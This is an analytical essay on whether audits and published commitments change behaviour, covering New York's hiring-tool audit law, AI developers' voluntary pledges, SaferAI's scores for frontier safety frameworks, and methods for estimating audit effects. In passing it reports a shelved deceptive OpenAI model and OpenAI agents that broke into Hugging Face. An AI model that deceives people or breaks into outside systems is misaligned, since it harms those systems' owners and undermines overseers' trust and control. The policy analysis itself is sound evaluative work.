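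An employer can have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. A single violation that continues all year costs at most $547,500, so if there is a 1% chance of paying that much, the expected fine is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more. When the expected fine for not publishing is this small, the employers most likely to publish are those with good results. The maximum fine could be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation, but a higher maximum would matter only if the law were enforced.

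Employers also had to repeat the audit each year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, auditing them or publishing the results. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to cover the same period as the previous year's, so comparing the two could not show whether anything had improved.

Local Law 144 led to some audits and created business for at least 11 audit organisations, but these studies do not show that employers in New York now discriminate less.

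### Scoring pledges from public evidence

AI developers' voluntary pledges raise a similar problem. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models before release with outside help and protect the weights of unreleased models. An outsider can score such promises by listing acceptable evidence for each one, searching the company's publications for it and awarding points for what turns up.

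Scoring companies on what they publish works fairly well for testing, because system cards describe many of the tests, but badly for protecting model weights. A company with excellent security may publish almost nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, and then it gets the same zero as a company with poor security. There is no doubt, though, that the promise applies to the company, since the company signed it.

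A high score can also mislead. A company that already tested its models in 2022 could get full marks for the testing pledge without having changed anything. To credit the pledge, the scorer would need to know what the company did before it signed, and public records from that time are often thin. When scores are based on publications, companies can also raise them by writing more about their safety work, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't mean the companies are doing more of it.

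The pledge developers made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check because they promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A year later, twelve companies had one. But OpenAI had published its first in 2023, so the summit cannot explain all twelve. It probably had more influence on companies that had shown less interest in such frameworks.

### What developers' frameworks promise

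*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the safety organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, examines what the twelve documents commit the companies to do. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explained each of the 780 scores and quoted supporting text from the framework, so a company that disagrees can point to any passage they misread.

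The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety practices. But a company that adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve would score 54%, so the typical framework falls well short of what competitors have already promised. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%.

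G42, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored at least 50% for promising outside audits, with G42 the highest, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role but didn't describe it in detail. Although G42 scored highest on outside audits, it wrote little about who inside the company would have to deal with the findings.

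These scores measure companies' documented commitments, which the researchers acknowledge may not match what companies actually do. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring takes judgement. A company could score zero despite having a good internal audit team, because its framework never mentions the team, or score high while ignoring its own document.

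Companies can also change their frameworks, and the researchers found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was making an honest correction or backing away from a commitment. Revisions also make compliance hard to compare over time. Suppose the company with five models changes "we finish testing before release" to "we aim to finish testing before release". Next year's auditor could find no deviations, and compliance would appear to have improved, even if the tests end just as late as before.

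The researchers hope that public scores will push companies to do better, and they cite research in which organisations often responded to public ratings. They scored the companies' frameworks but didn't test whether the scores changed what companies did. Someone could score the next versions on the same 65 criteria, though better scores might mean only that companies had learned what the scorers were looking for.

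### Outside reviews of developers

A review of whether a developer follows its own framework would be much better evidence than a score for the framework's text. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews. A published report would show that a review changed something only if it named the clauses the reviewer checked, described any deviations, stated what the company did about them and included a later check. A report that found no deviations would be welcome but would not show whether the review had improved anything.

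METR examined different questions in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and its investigation at OpenAI, and it didn't check compliance with a framework clause by clause in either. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to do such a check, if the arrangement lasts and little is redacted.

There is better evidence that outside testing has changed models, because developers fixed the safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release. It is reasonable to credit the testers with those fixes, at least where the developer did not already know about the problem.

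The evidence that written commitments have restrained companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave up time against its competitors when it paused some work on Astra and again when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A written standard makes it harder for managers to argue that a particular model is an exception. But OpenAI might have held back a deceptive model anyway, since customers would have noticed the deception eventually. OpenAI also had a published framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

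### Which comparison would show better conduct?

To credit an audit with an improvement, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They could do this in Gujarat because a lottery decided which plants got the new audit system. New York City could have phased in its law by lottery, but the law applied to every covered employer at once.

The next best method is to compare the change in New York with the change in places that have no such law. Let A be the share of positions where a tool shows adverse impact. The estimated effect is:

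(A in New York after − A in New York before) − (A elsewhere after − A elsewhere before)

Suppose the share fell from 12% to 7% in New York and from 11% to 9% elsewhere. New York improved by five percentage points, but two of those points would probably have come without the law, so the law's estimated effect is three points.

Hiring vendors hold the necessary records. The pymetrics data could supply the "before" figures, because they end six months before the city began enforcing the law, but someone would have to persuade the vendor to release later records. Even then, the comparison could mislead in at least two ways. First, employers may abandon the worst tools in New York, which would make the remaining ones look better while the rejected applicants face human reviewers whose decisions nobody measures. The study should therefore cover all applicants, however the employer assessed them.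 Second, a vendor that fixes its model because of the New York law may sell the fixed version everywhere. Applicants elsewhere would benefit too, so the formula would understate the law's effect. Missing data would also be a problem here, since about 60% of the pymetrics applicants gave no race.

Frontier AI has too few companies for this method. Illinois will also require audits of all large developers that qualify, so there will be no similar group to compare them with. Researchers could still compare counts from before and after audits begin. For example, if six developers each release five models a year, access and test logs could show how many of the 30 models finished testing before release. Suppose the count was 24 in the last year without audits and 29 in the first year with them. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance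 about one time in ten. Lawsuits and European enforcement could also explain part of the increase.

Within each company, an auditor could pick half of the framework's clauses by lottery, tell the company which ones, and audit only those for a year. A second auditor would then check all of them. If the company had complied with 95% of the audited clauses and 80% of the others, the difference would be some evidence that auditing improves compliance. It could also mean that staff had neglected the unaudited clauses, so researchers would need to know how well the company had complied with both halves before the year began. For the Illinois audits, they would need to collect those earlier figures during 2027.
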